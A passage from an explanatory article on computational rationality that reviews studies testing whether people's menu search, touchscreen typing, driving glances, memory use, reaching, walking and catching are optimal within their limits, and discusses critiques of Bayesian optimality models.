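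Gilles Bailly and colleagues had recorded people's eye movements in menus of 8 or 12 items, arranged alphabetically, by meaning or in no order. Chen and colleagues trained the model on menus with the same statistics, and took its limits from earlier research instead of fitting them to these recordings. They compared how often people and the model looked at the target when it was at each position in the menu. The model accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in alphabetical menus, 80 per cent in menus grouped by meaning and 65 per cent in unordered ones. In the grouped menus it often looked at the first item of each group, apparently because that item indicated what the group contained. It also predicted that longer menus take longer to search. But its searches were too slow overall, it exaggerated the effect of alphabetical order on gaze, and it did badly when the target was at the top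 of an unordered menu.

The model also predicted that search is slower when people know what the target means but not the exact word. People in this condition can't look for a word of the right length, so Chen and colleagues removed the length information from the model and changed nothing else. The model's average search time rose from 1.46 to 2.18 seconds. People are also slower in this condition, and in the model the slowdown comes from losing the length information. However, the comparison covers only the direction of the effect, not its size.

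The agreement on eye movements is less secure. The model has up to 800 million possible states for an eight-item menu, and it was trained on 20 million searches. Chen and colleagues point out that real menus produce only a small part of those states, but the trained policy may still not be the best one. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues later fitted the model to people's click times, and versions fitted to individual users generally predicted better than one fitted to the whole population. In contrast, one shared set of values was enough for the pedestrians at the virtual crossing.

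Every menu is new to Chen's simulated user, so the model does not apply to a command that somebody uses every day. Bailly, Duarte and colleagues later modelled how people's strategies change with practice. Their model uses the menu and a person's experience with it to predict when the person will scan the items in order, look at random or go to a remembered position.

### One pair of eyes for the keyboard and the text

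Typists cannot feel the keys on a touchscreen, so they need their eyes to guide the finger as well as to check the text. In an experiment by Xinhui Jiang and colleagues, people typing with one finger looked at the keyboard 70 per cent of the time and glanced up at the text about four times per sentence.

A rough calculation shows why neither constant checking nor a single check at the end would be best. Suppose a typist checks the text after every *n* characters. Each check takes *c* seconds, each keypress takes *d* seconds, and each character has a probability *e* of being wrong. An error is on average n/2 characters old when the typist finds it, so deleting and retyping takes about *n* keypresses. The cost per character is then

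c/n + e·d·n

which is lowest at n = √(c/(e·d)). With a check of 0.6 seconds, a keypress of 0.38 seconds and an error rate of 8 per cent, the typist should check every 4.4 characters, or between four and five times in a sentence of 20 characters. If autocorrect removed half of the errors, about three checks would be enough.

This calculation uses a fixed interval, but real typists look up more often when they suspect a mistake. Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Touchscreen Typing As Optimal Supervisory Control*, reproduced this with four connected policies. One moves the finger, one moves the eyes and one proofreads. The finger's estimated position becomes less certain while the eyes are elsewhere, and the proofreading policy continually updates an estimate of the probability that the text contains an error. The fourth policy, the supervisor, selects whether the eyes are used to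 guide the finger or to proofread, and how fast the finger should move. Its reward comes at the end of the sentence and is lower the longer the typing took and the more errors remain.

Jokinen and colleagues took the model's parameters from earlier research and the design of the task rather than fitting them to the typing data. They compared the model's typing with that of 30 people, who each typed 20 sentences. *CRTypist* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) then introduced a successor that takes the screen's pixels as input and has to keep what it has typed in memory. The table gives averages per sentence, and its values for people come from the same experiment.

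| Measure | People | 2021 model | CRTypist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finger: words per minute | 27.2 | 25.2 | 28.9 |
| One finger: backspaces | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| One finger: glances at the text | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| One finger: time looking at the keyboard | 70% | 87% | 71% |
| One finger: errors left in the text | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Two thumbs: words per minute | 39.3 | about 32 | 34.8 |
| Two thumbs: backspaces | 3.6 | about 0 | 5.2 |
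| Two thumbs: glances at the text | 3.4 | about 3 | 4.6 |

The 2021 model predicted one-finger typing well for a model with no fitted parameters. Jokinen and colleagues counted a prediction as good if it fell within one standard deviation of the human average and as acceptable within three. This standard is lenient, since a simulated typist who never pressed backspace would be only 1.4 standard deviations from the average and would still count as acceptable. They also tested twelve relations, such as whether sentences with more corrections took longer to type and whether typists looked up more often when they made corrections. All twelve went in the same direction in the model as in people, and nine were close in strength. This is better evidence, because a model could match the averages without relating errors to glances correctly.

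The 2021 model largely failed to predict typing with two thumbs. People's time between keypresses fell from 384 to 272 milliseconds, while the model's fell only from 399 to 376. People also made more errors with two thumbs, whereas the model made fewer. In the model, shorter movements are more accurate, so using two thumbs should have improved both speed and accuracy. Jokinen and colleagues suspect that they left out a physical constraint that keeps the thumbs near the corners of the phone, which lets people move them quickly without losing track of them.

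CRTypist corrects this, but it relies on three parameters that Shi and colleagues fitted to human data: how long the eyes take to read something, how accurate the finger is, and how quickly the typist becomes unsure of what they have typed. They chose the values that best matched people's typing speed, backspaces and glances at the text, so agreement on those three measures is weak evidence for the model. Even so, CRTypist predicts too many glances, and is less accurate on this measure than the unfitted 2021 model. Shi and colleagues did not fit the model to the share of time spent looking at the keyboard, and its prediction for that is within one percentage point of the figure for people typing with one finger.

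It also leaves too few errors in the text. *Typoist* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on errors, which its model produces through several mechanisms. The model's controller sets how much attention goes to finding and fixing them. Typists can make fewer mistakes by slowing down and checking more, but someone sending a quick message may not want to. The number of errors therefore depends on the typist's goals as well as finger accuracy.

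### New keyboards and older typists

A boundedly optimal model retrained on a new keyboard should predict how people will type on it. Shi and colleagues tested this by retraining their model, CRTypist, on two non-QWERTY layouts. On CHUBON, which puts common letters near the middle, it typed 34.8 words per minute with one finger, compared with a published figure of 33.3. On KALQ, a split layout for two thumbs, it typed 39.2 words per minute, compared with 40.2 for people.

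The more useful prediction for a designer is how much faster a new layout is than the old one. For KALQ, CRTypist predicted a gain of 2.6 words per minute, and the human study found 4.2. For CHUBON, the model predicted a gain over QWERTY of about 6. The published figure comes from research on stylus keyboards, where speeds for four layouts, including QWERTY, ranged from 30 to 38. CHUBON's advantage over QWERTY there cannot have been much more than 3. The model correctly predicts that both layouts are faster, but it underestimates KALQ's gain and overestimates CHUBON's. Its eye and finger control also had to be retrained for the new letter positions, so the predictions apply to practised users and don't cover how long the practice takes.

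CRTypist predicts almost the same typing speed for different ordinary QWERTY keyboards. People typed 34.8 words per minute on Google's Gboard, 32.7 on SwiftKey and 30.5 on GO Keyboard, while the model predicted between 28.3 and 28.6 on all three. It also predicted the least use of the backspace key on Gboard, where people used it most. Different people may have chosen different keyboards, which would explain part of the human difference, but the comparison gives no evidence that the model can predict which design works better when the layout is the same.

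Making autocorrect more reliable led the simulated typist in the 2021 model to type faster and look up less often, as expected from the rough calculation, but Jokinen and colleagues did not compare this with people. CRTypist typed about 2 words per minute faster after it was retrained with autocorrect. In the large online data set that Shi and colleagues used, people typing with one finger averaged 30.6 words per minute without assistance and 31.2 with autocorrect. The two groups may differ in other ways, so we can't tell from these figures how large the gain should be.

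The model's account of ageing shows how a fitted limit can mislead. Shi and colleagues kept the eye and finger parameters fixed and fitted only the memory parameter λ to each age group's typing. In the model, a typist's certainty about the text falls as e^(−λτ), where τ is the time since they last checked it. The fitted λ rose from 0.032 for people aged 10 to 19 to 0.285 for those aged 50 to 59. If τ is in seconds, certainty halves in about 22 seconds for the youngest group and 2.4 seconds for the oldest. Memory is unlikely to decay nine times as fast in healthy people in their fifties, so λ probably also reflects slower movements, weaker eyesight and less experience with phones. Even so, the model's speed fell by only 5.3 words per minute between the youngest and oldest groups, compared with 11.9 in people.

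Shi and colleagues describe this as a successful prediction and report a correlation of −0.96 between λ and typing speed. But they chose each λ to match the speed of its group, and a higher λ slows the model down, so we should expect a strong correlation. A real prediction would use memory tests of people of different ages to derive their typing speeds.

### When to look back at the road

Drivers become less certain about the road while they look at a screen in the car. Jussi Jokinen, Tuomo Kujala and Antti Oulasvirta modelled this with a supervisor that divides gaze between driving and searching the display. Jokinen and colleagues later described driving as the only complex everyday task to which optimal supervisory control had been applied before it was applied to typing.

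Looking at a screen for longer gives a driver more time to search it but makes the car more likely to leave its lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on either side. If the driver holds the wheel still while looking at the screen, any error in the car's direction makes it drift sideways. If that error is random with a standard deviation of half a degree, the car typically drifts 0.22 metres per second at 90 km/h. The probability of leaving the lane is then about 0.01 per cent after one second, 5 per cent after two and 19 per cent after three.

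Suppose finding a song takes six seconds of looking at the screen. A driver who takes two three-second glances has about a 35 per cent chance of leaving the lane during the search. The chance falls to 15 per cent with three two-second glances and 0.06 per cent with six one-second glances. But shorter glances make the search take longer, because the driver looks back at the road more often. A two-second glance at 45 km/h is as risky as a one-second glance at 90 km/h. A boundedly optimal driver should therefore look away for longer at low speed, and for less time when the lane is narrow or the car's direction is hard to judge.

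The supervisor in the driving model weighs the two tasks by how much each would gain from the driver's gaze at that moment, given what the driver believes about the risk. Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta compared the model's behaviour with that of people in a driving simulator. As the demands of the two tasks changed, people adjusted how they looked at the display and how far they strayed from the middle of the lane, and the model's predictions agreed with both. This supports the idea that glances at a screen are a response to uncertainty and not simply a habit. But people in a simulator risk nothing by leaving the lane, so they may look away for longer than they would on a road. In the model this would be a difference in reward, not in the driver's limits. A strong test would be to estimate a driver's limits in the simulator and use them, without further fitting, to predict the same driver's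 glances in a real car.

The approach has since spread to tasks that need more understanding. Chartist, a 2025 model by Danqing Shi and others, simulates how people move their eyes over a chart to answer a question about it. A language model selects what to look for next, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning moves the eyes. The simulated eye movements resemble people's in several kinds of chart-reading task. However, only the policy derives behaviour from stated limits and a reward. The language model's choices reflect the text it was trained on, so even if they look human, they are not evidence that people read charts in a boundedly optimal way.

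### Remembering instead of looking again

People can also look less often by remembering more. *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (Gray, Sims and colleagues, 2006) tested how people choose between looking and remembering. Participants copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks on a computer screen. The pattern stayed covered until they moved the mouse over it, and in one experiment it then appeared after a delay of 0 to 3.2 seconds.

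As the wait grew longer, people looked less often and remembered more. With no wait, they uncovered the pattern 5.6 times and placed 2.0 blocks correctly after the first look. With a wait of 3.2 seconds, they uncovered it 2.9 times and placed 3.6 blocks correctly after the first look. The first look grew from 1.6 to 4.6 seconds, which suggests they spent the extra time memorising. In another experiment, people had to click a button to see the pattern, and shrinking the button had a similar effect.

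Gray and colleagues proposed that the mind has no preference between memory and movement, and chooses whatever takes less time. Some psychologists had argued that people avoid using their memory whenever they can look instead. Taken literally, this means that people should memorise one block at a time however long the wait, but they did not. Gray and colleagues built a model with an established theory of how quickly memories form and fade, and used Q-learning to find the strategy that finished the task soonest. They fitted four parameters to the number of blocks people placed after the first look. With the same parameters, the model then accounted for 98 per cent of the variation between conditions in the length of the first look and 97 per cent in the number of looks. The model had not been fitted to these two measures, but they came from the same waiting times used in the fitting.

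The test is less precise than these percentages suggest, because the strategies are nearly equal in value. With no wait, the model estimates a total time of 26.4 seconds for memorising two blocks at first, 26.5 for memorising one and 27.9 for trying to memorise all eight. One of the fitted parameters allows for imperfect choices. With it, the model picks the faster of two strategies 88 per cent of the time if they differ by a second, but only 55 per cent if they differ by a tenth of a second. The data show that people shift towards memory when looking takes longer, but not that they find the exact optimum.

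Saving time at each step can also make the whole task take longer. In an earlier study by Wayne Gray and Wai-Tat Fu, people programmed a simulated video recorder. Some could look up the programme details by clicking on a box, while others had to memorise them beforehand. Those who could look them up often relied on half-remembered details instead, and they made more errors and needed more attempts than those who had memorised them. Gray and colleagues therefore expect people to optimise over periods of about a third of a second to three seconds. They predict that people will keep doing worse than they could when saving a moment now leads to a long delay later.

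Howes, Duggan and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Short-term Remembering as Boundedly Optimal Strategy Choice*, predicted the choices of individuals. Participants copied names from a simulated email program into a calendar. In the first phase, the researchers told them how many names to memorise at a time, from three to nine, and measured how quickly they copied names correctly with each number. In the second phase, participants chose the number themselves. The researchers calculated the best number for each person from that person's first-phase performance, without fitting it to the choices.

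In the first experiment, 55 per cent of the choices made by 40 people matched the predicted number of names. Another 8 per cent were one name below the prediction, and 17 per cent were one name above it. This is strong evidence against a general reluctance to use memory. The predictions were less good at explaining differences between people, accounting for only 12 per cent of the variation in the average number chosen. A harsher penalty for errors did not change the choices.

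In the second experiment, Howes and colleagues changed the reward for 10 of the 20 participants, so that copying many names at once earned disproportionately more points. These 10 people chose 7.0 names on average, while the other group chose 5.1. The predictions now accounted for 59 per cent of the variation between people, but much of this probably reflects the difference between the two groups. The predicted number matched 46 per cent of individual choices.

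Practice complicates the result. People get better at a strategy they stick with, so a strategy can become optimal because they chose it. One participant chose to memorise six names at a time, although this became the best number for that participant only after more trials.

Across both experiments, 13 of the 60 participants kept choosing to remember a number of names that was not the best for them, although their own results made the best number fairly clear. Ten of the 13 tried to remember too many, usually by one name. Howes and colleagues suggest that such people may be anticipating how well they will do after more practice. Several hundred more trials would test this, because the longer lists should eventually become the faster choice if the suggestion is right.

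## Does it predict how people reach, walk and catch?

In the experiments on remembering names, Howes and colleagues measured what each person could do before predicting what that person would choose. Movement allows the same kind of test with better measurements, because an experimenter can record where a finger lands over hundreds of attempts and calculate the best behaviour for that hand.

### Pointing next to a penalty

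In 2003, Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy had people touch a screen with fast movements. Touching a green circle with a radius of 9 mm earned 100 points. Touching a red circle of the same size, which overlapped or touched the green one, lost 100 or 500 points, and a touch in the overlap counted for both. As in the example of the 10 mm strip, the best place to aim is off the green circle's centre, away from the red circle. How far off depends on the points, the positions of the circles and how much the person's touches scatter.

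The scatter is the spread of a person's touches around their average position. It can be estimated wherever that average lies, so the best aim is a prediction that does not depend on the aim the person chose. According to Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, people in the 2003 experiment earned between 92 and 107 per cent of what the best aim would earn on average. (A lucky run can push the figure above 100.)

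Later experiments gave similar results. *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* compared adults' aims with the best aims and found a slope of 0.97, where perfect agreement would give 1. But the best aims accounted for only 52 per cent of the variation in people's aims, so the agreement is closer on average than for individuals. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) made the value of a target fall steadily to zero, so people had to trade speed against accuracy. They first measured each person's accuracy under four time limits, then found that 13 of 16 people performed about as well as the best choice of speed would allow.

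Earnings are a weak test, though, because small aiming errors reduce them only slightly. On the 10 mm strip, aiming 1 mm away from the best point lowers the score by only about 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person in the 2003 task who knows the size of their scatter but wrongly believes that touches spread evenly over a disc instead of clustering in the middle. This person would aim less than 1 mm from the best point and earn 97 per cent of the maximum.

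They therefore tested directly how well people knew their own scatter. After long practice at hitting targets, 18 people saw pairs of targets, a rectangle and a circle, and judged which would be easier to hit. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.4, so a tall rectangle was easier to hit than a wide one of the same size. Eight people chose as if only the area of the target mattered. Of the other ten, eight chose as if their touches scattered equally in all directions.

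This result counts against the idea that people accurately represent their own motor noise. It is weaker evidence against bounded optimality, because participants judged the targets without trying to hit them at the time. Someone who has learned from experience where to aim may aim well without being able to compare two unfamiliar shapes.

### Too close to the edge

People do worse when the best aim is hard to guess. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* (Ota, Shinya and Kudo, 2015) describes an experiment by Shih-Wei Wu and colleagues in which people would not aim at the best point, which lay inside a penalty circle and outside the target.

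Ota and colleagues used a timing task, in which every choice takes the same effort. People pressed a button near a target time, about 2.3 seconds after a signal. In one condition, pressing exactly on time earned 100 points, each 23 milliseconds early took off one point, and pressing late earned nothing. Given how much their timing varied, people would have earned the most by pressing 270 milliseconds early on average. They pressed 154 milliseconds early, and earned 7,687 points over 100 trials when the best timing would have earned 8,383. When early presses earned nothing instead, people pressed late, but not late enough. In both conditions, their average press was only about 60 per cent as far from the target time as it should have been.

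In two other conditions, early and late errors were penalised equally, and people's timing was close to optimal. But the best time to aim for was the middle, however much a person's timing varied. Someone who ignored their own variability would do just as well, so these conditions do not test whether people allow for it.

Ota and colleagues suggest that people may underestimate their variability or overvalue high scores, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. In Zhang's experiment, more people chose as if they overestimated their variability than as if they underestimated it, which makes a general tendency to underestimate it less likely. People also did not improve between the first 50 trials and the last 50. But 100 trials is not much practice, and the points were not worth money, so the result is stronger evidence against the claim that people are always boundedly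 optimal than against the claim that they become so with practice.

In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) gave people more practice and paid them. Each of the 120 participants made 600 eye movements to a bar with a reward half and a penalty half. Both the reward and the penalty grew towards the middle, and the penalty was twice as large. The best place to look was on the reward side, between about 0.7 and 1.1 degrees from the middle. On average, participants looked 0.84 degrees from the middle, but individuals ranged from far too risky to far too cautious.

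People who saw their score after every movement did best and differed least from one another. When they misjudged a movement, they were more often too risky than too cautious, whereas the other groups made both errors about equally often. People who saw a summary of their last 30 movements did worse, even though a summary contains more information about variability. In the second half of the experiment, the researchers added random errors to the feedback, so people appeared less accurate. The best response was to look 0.24 to 0.28 degrees further from the middle, but people shifted by 0.09 degrees. They may have blamed the equipment for some of the extra error, since the researchers had told them a different algorithm would now compute where they had looked.

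### Correcting only the errors that matter

During slower movements, people can also notice and correct errors. Older theories assumed that the brain plans a path for the hand and then corrects every departure from it. In 2002, Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed optimal feedback control instead. They looked for the best policy for turning an estimate of the body's position and speed into muscle commands, given that every command takes effort and adds motor noise.

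Take two fingers that press together and have to produce a certain total force. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the two fingers, u₁ and u₂ the corrections, and *k* the price of correcting, which covers both effort and added noise. The cost to minimise is

(e₁ + e₂ + u₁ + u₂)² + k(u₁² + u₂²)

and the best corrections are

u₁ = u₂ = −(e₁ + e₂)/(2 + k)

The best corrections depend only on the total error. If one finger presses 2 newtons too hard and the other 2 newtons too softly, the best policy corrects neither, because doing so would take effort and add noise without improving the total. If both press 1 newton too hard and *k* is 0.1, each should ease off by 0.95 newtons.

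The theory predicts that people's movements should vary most in ways that do not affect the task. When Todorov and Jordan had people move a hand through a series of widely spaced targets, the paths differed more between the targets than at them. Changing the target's width is a sharper test, because a fixed habit of returning to a planned path would produce the same correction for any width. *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning* notes that people correct a sideways error more strongly when the target is narrow than when it is wide.

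Optimal feedback control has a practical advantage over deep reinforcement learning when the mechanics are linear and the penalties are quadratic. A computer can then calculate the best policy directly, so poor training cannot explain a mismatch between the model and people's movements. Modellers still have to choose how much weight to give effort relative to accuracy, and they often choose it to fit the movements. As a result, the theory is better at predicting which errors people correct than how strongly they correct them.

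### Finding an invisible path

In *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise*, Chen, Mohr and Galea (2017) measured people's limits in two tasks and used them to predict performance in a third. In the third task, people slid a finger across a desk to match an invisible curve. After each attempt they saw a score of up to 50, based on how closely they matched the curve's direction and curvature. They had 25 attempts at each of 24 curves.

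One of the other two tasks removed the movement. The same people searched for a hidden cell in a grid of 21 by 21 by clicking on cells, with columns in place of direction and rows in place of curvature. The score followed the same formula,

50 × (1 − 0.5Δα − 0.5Δβ)

where Δα and Δβ are the errors in the two dimensions and neighbouring cells differ by 0.1. A score of 35 therefore means that the target is six steps away, counting steps across and steps up or down together. Someone who knew the formula could rule out all but 24 of the 441 cells after one such click. Participants did not know it, and the model represents how unsure they were about it by a single number, Γ. A simulated person with a high Γ learns less from each score. The researchers fitted Γ to each person's clicks.

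In the remaining task, people traced ten visible curves five times each, and the scatter of their tracings measured their motor noise. The researchers combined the two measurements to predict each person's learning on the invisible curves without further fitting. On average across all 24 participants, the model accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in scores from attempt to attempt.

Excluding four people who drew mostly straight lines raises the figure to 76 per cent. But 63 per cent is a fairer test of bounded optimality, because those four missed points that a good strategy would have found. Any learning curve that rises and levels off would also account for some of the variation, so the better evidence comes from replacing each person's own measurements with group averages. Among the remaining 20 people, the mean squared error rose from 11.3 to 20.4 with average motor noise and to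 26.9 with average Γ, so both individual measurements improved the predictions.

In a follow-up with six new people, Chen and colleagues added each person's motor noise to the scores in the clicking task. People then learned at about the same rate in both tasks, as expected if motor noise is the main difference between the tasks. The model predicted better performance than people achieved on strongly bent curves that crossed from one side to the other. It used the same motor noise for every curve, but people may draw these curves less accurately.

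Unlike most of the models described earlier, this one includes learning. After every score, the simulated person updates a belief about where the target is, and the policy uses that belief to choose the next attempt. Both people and the model made small changes after a new best score and larger ones after a worse score, a pattern psychologists call "win-stay, lose-shift". Chen and colleagues argue that this pattern is the boundedly optimal response here, not an irrational reaction to losses.

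### Less time to plan

In the experiment by Schach and colleagues with four overlapping targets, people had to start moving within one of two strict time limits. They took 154 milliseconds on average to react under the tighter limit and 202 under the looser one. The movement always lasted 300 milliseconds. With less time to plan, people's landing points scattered more widely. They also moved about 4 per cent faster, but the difference in scatter remained when the researchers compared movements of equal speed, so it came mostly from planning.

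The extra time increased the information that people's movements carried about the target from 1.42 to 1.56 bits, or by about 0.3 bits for each additional tenth of a second. To measure how well people used this information, Schach and colleagues calculated an efficiency:

(actual hit rate − best hit rate with no information) / (best hit rate with the same information − best hit rate with no information)

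The calculation included each person's motor noise. Average efficiency was above 92 per cent when all four targets were equally likely. It was about 86 per cent when one target was much more likely than the others, perhaps because people had not fully adapted to the odds.

High efficiency here means only that people wasted little of the information they used. Someone who plans carelessly hits fewer targets, but their movements also carry less information, so the standard they are measured against is lower too. The experiment does not show whether people could have used more information in 154 milliseconds.

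### How fast to walk

Walking speed is a trade-off between energy and time. Suppose that walking at speed *v* uses p + qv² watts per kilogram of body weight, and that the walker would spend *c* joules per kilogram to save a second. The total cost per metre is

(p + c)/v + qv

which is lowest at v = √((p + c)/q). Henry Ralston's measurements from 1958 put *p* at about 2.0 and *q* at about 1.3. Someone who places no value on time should then walk at 1.2 m/s, and someone with *c* = 1 should walk at 1.5 m/s.

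This formula applies to steady walking, but many everyday walks are only a few steps long. In 2023, Carlisle and Kuo calculated the best speed at every step of a short walk using their pendulum model of walking, which later supplied the effort term in Wang's pedestrian model. Speeding up takes energy, and a short walk leaves little time to benefit from the higher speed. The model therefore predicts that on short walks people speed up and then slow down without reaching their usual pace, and that on longer walks they move faster and more steadily.

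Ten people walked various short distances. A model in which walkers minimise energy plus a penalty for time explained their speeds better than minimising energy per metre alone. Some people walked faster than others, but everyone's speed rose and fell in a similar way, as the model predicts for people with similar bodies who value time differently.

The model predicts the shape of these curves from the mechanics of walking. It does not predict the value of time, a preference that Carlisle and Kuo inferred from how fast people walked. A person might walk slowly because they put a low value on time or because their gait uses more energy, and speed alone does not show which. Measuring their oxygen use would help to separate the two explanations.

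### Running to catch a ball

A fielder who runs to catch a high ball could predict where it will land and run there. But many psychologists think that fielders follow a simple visual rule. In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that if a fielder is standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the angle at which they look up to it rises at a constant rate. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that stays up for *T* seconds is at height (g/2)t(T − t) after *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If its horizontal speed is *u*, it is still u(T − t) away. Dividing height by distance gives

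tan(angle) = gt/(2u)

For a ball with a horizontal speed of 15 m/s, the tangent rises by 0.33 every second. If the rise slows down, the ball will land in front of the fielder, who should run forward. If the rise speeds up, the ball will go overhead. The fielder does not need to know the ball's speed or where it will land.

In 2016 Boris Belousov and colleagues argued that such rules result from optimisation, even though they look like an alternative to it. They described catching as a POMDP with noisy vision, a delay in perception and a limit on how fast the fielder can run, and computed the best policy. When the fielder had enough time to keep watching the ball, this policy behaved like four rules of thumb that psychologists had proposed, including Chapman's. When reaction time took up more of the flight, or the ratio of visual noise to movement noise changed, the best policy relied more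 on prediction.

The evidence is a simulation, so it shows what a fielder with certain limits should do. It also shows that people could follow Chapman's rule and still be boundedly optimal. But their following it is only weak evidence for bounded optimality, since a fielder who had learned only that rule would run the same way. The two accounts differ when the rule stops being optimal. Experimenters could hide the ball partway through its flight, or shorten the flight, and see whether fielders switch to prediction when the model does.

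### Simulated arms

All these models reduce the body to something simple, such as a scatter of landing points or a pendulum. A real arm has many muscles and joints, and it can reach the same point in countless ways. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to test whether a realistic model of the arm moves like a human arm when given only simple aims.

A common test is Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954. The time a person needs to hit a target of width *W* at distance *D* is

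time = a + b log₂(2D/W)

where *a* and *b* are constants for the person and the task. Halving the width of a target or doubling its distance adds the same amount of time, *b* seconds.

Motor noise gives people a reason to slow down for small targets, but noise alone does not produce Fitts's law. If noisy forces push a simple mass towards a target without correction, halving the target's width quadruples the time needed. Corrections along the way bring the time closer to Fitts's law. If each correction removes nine-tenths of the remaining distance, a target one-tenth as wide needs one more correction. How the best policy moves a real arm depends on how quickly muscles respond and how the joints interact, so researchers have to simulate it.

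In 2021, Florian Fischer and colleagues trained a simulated arm with seven independent joint movements to touch targets of various sizes as quickly as possible. Its movements were subject to both constant noise and noise that grew with the size of the motor command. The training used no human movement data, but the arm's movements closely followed Fitts's law. They also followed the two-thirds power law, which describes how people slow down in curves, with the hand moving half as fast in a bend eight times as tight. This is good evidence that minimising movement time with a noisy arm is enough to produce both laws, but it doesn't show that the simulated arm moves like a human one in other respects, since quite different movements can take the same time.

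Fischer's model simplified the muscles and received the exact position of the target. In 2022, Aleksi Ikkala, Fischer and colleagues built a simulated user with individual muscles and gave it a camera image instead of the target's position. At each step, the policy receives the image and the state of the arm and sends a signal to every muscle. A physics program then calculates how the arm moves. The simulated user learned to point, follow a moving target, press the correct button out of several, and park a remote-controlled car with a joystick. Its pointing also showed regularities found in human pointing.

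Training a simulated arm usually takes more than a reward for success. In 2025, Hannah Selder, Fischer and colleagues varied the reward in a button-pressing task. The simulated user succeeded only when it received both a bonus for finishing and an incentive to stay close to the target. A penalty for effort was optional, but the right size of penalty could make the movements less irregular.

The reward for being close to the button is a form of reward shaping, since nobody presses a button in order to be near it. Giving this reward at every moment favours covering most of the distance early, so a realistic movement may partly result from an incentive that people do not have. Fischer's 2021 result is easier to interpret because that model's only objective was to save time.

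Zhang, Wu and Maloney (2010), in *Planning multiple movements within a fixed time limit*, found that people are less accurate when an experimenter imposes the timing of a movement than when they choose the same timing themselves. The imposed timing reduced their expected winnings by about 17 per cent. The same arm can therefore have more than one trade-off between speed and accuracy, and a simulated arm may match one but not another. Fleig, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Mind & Motion*, write that researchers have not yet agreed on how to evaluate simulated users.

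Simulated vision is a further weak point. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) trained 247 simulated users of the Ikkala type to point at or follow targets, varying only the brightness of the objects and the background. With no other objects in view, pointing succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time. It worked best when target and background were both black, which would make the target hard for a person to see. When a second object of the same shape stood still beside the target, performance fell as the two became more similar in brightness. If the second object moved, its brightness hardly mattered.

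The simulated users trained on a black background were also the most fragile, and their pointing collapsed when brightness changed slightly after training. Selder and colleagues suspect that they had learned to treat every pixel that was not black as part of an object, a shortcut that fails when the background turns grey. Simulated users performed better at new brightness levels when the order from dark to light stayed the same, for example when the target remained darker than the background.

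The simulated users may have been close to optimal for the single scene in which they trained, whereas people learn to see in all kinds of light. Under Lewis and colleagues' definition, behaviour that is optimal in one environment can fail in another, and the modellers chose an environment much narrower than a human one. A designer who tested a dark screen against a light one on these simulated users might find a difference that no person would experience. Training each simulated user on many scenes might prevent this, but training one on a single scene already takes 12 hours.

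## What would show that people are not optimal within their limits?

In the timing experiment by Ota and colleagues, people did worse than their own measured abilities allowed, and so did some people in the name-copying experiment by Howes and colleagues. A defender of bounded optimality can reply to both results that the model may leave out a limit these people face, or that they may have cared about something besides the points. Critics object that this reply is always available, so no experiment could show that people are not boundedly optimal.

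### An explanation for every result

The objection is best known from a dispute about Bayesian models of the mind, which are closely related to the models in computational rationality. A Bayesian model assumes that people combine uncertain evidence with their earlier expectations (the prior) in the statistically best way, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that modellers can change the prior, the noise and the utility function in so many ways that such models can fit almost any result.

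Bowers and Davis give the example of penalty kicks in football. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump before the kick. In 2009 Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie argued that jumping is optimal because a goalkeeper who lets in a goal feels worse after standing still than after jumping. Bowers and Davis find this plausible, but they point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers would have called that optimal too, with saved penalties as the reward. The new reward explains something only if it also predicts other behaviour, such as goalkeepers waiting more often in training, when nobody blames them for standing still.

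Their example about speed is closer to road crossing. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson proposed that people have a prior expectation that things move slowly, and rely on it when they see badly. They acknowledged having no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers later found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast, and Stocker and Simoncelli replied that this would also fit a prior that rises at high speeds.

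Bowers and Davis also complain that researchers rarely compare optimal models with simpler ones. A rule that merely works well will usually predict much the same behaviour as the best rule, so a good fit does not show which rule people use. The button-press study of pedestrians has this weakness. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that task selection is a problem, because people will look more optimal than they are if researchers mainly report tasks in which people do well.

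In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love published a related critique of what they called "Bayesian Fundamentalism", the attempt to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without describing how the mind works or measuring the environment to which it has supposedly adapted. They recommended "Bayesian Enlightenment", which combines optimality with mechanisms. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a commentary on their article, described a wider tendency to call human judgments rational after the data have been collected.

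Computational rationality avoids part of this criticism because the modeller has to specify mechanisms such as blurred vision, slow reactions and fading memory. But the modeller can also adjust each one, so a computationally rational model can have even more freedom than the Bayesian models that Bowers and Davis criticised.

### A tool or a claim about people?

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had misunderstood why researchers build Bayesian models and had not tested the approach against any specific alternative. In their view, optimality allows a "teleological explanation", which explains a behaviour by the purpose it serves. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that in practice researchers also treat a successful model as evidence that people are optimal.

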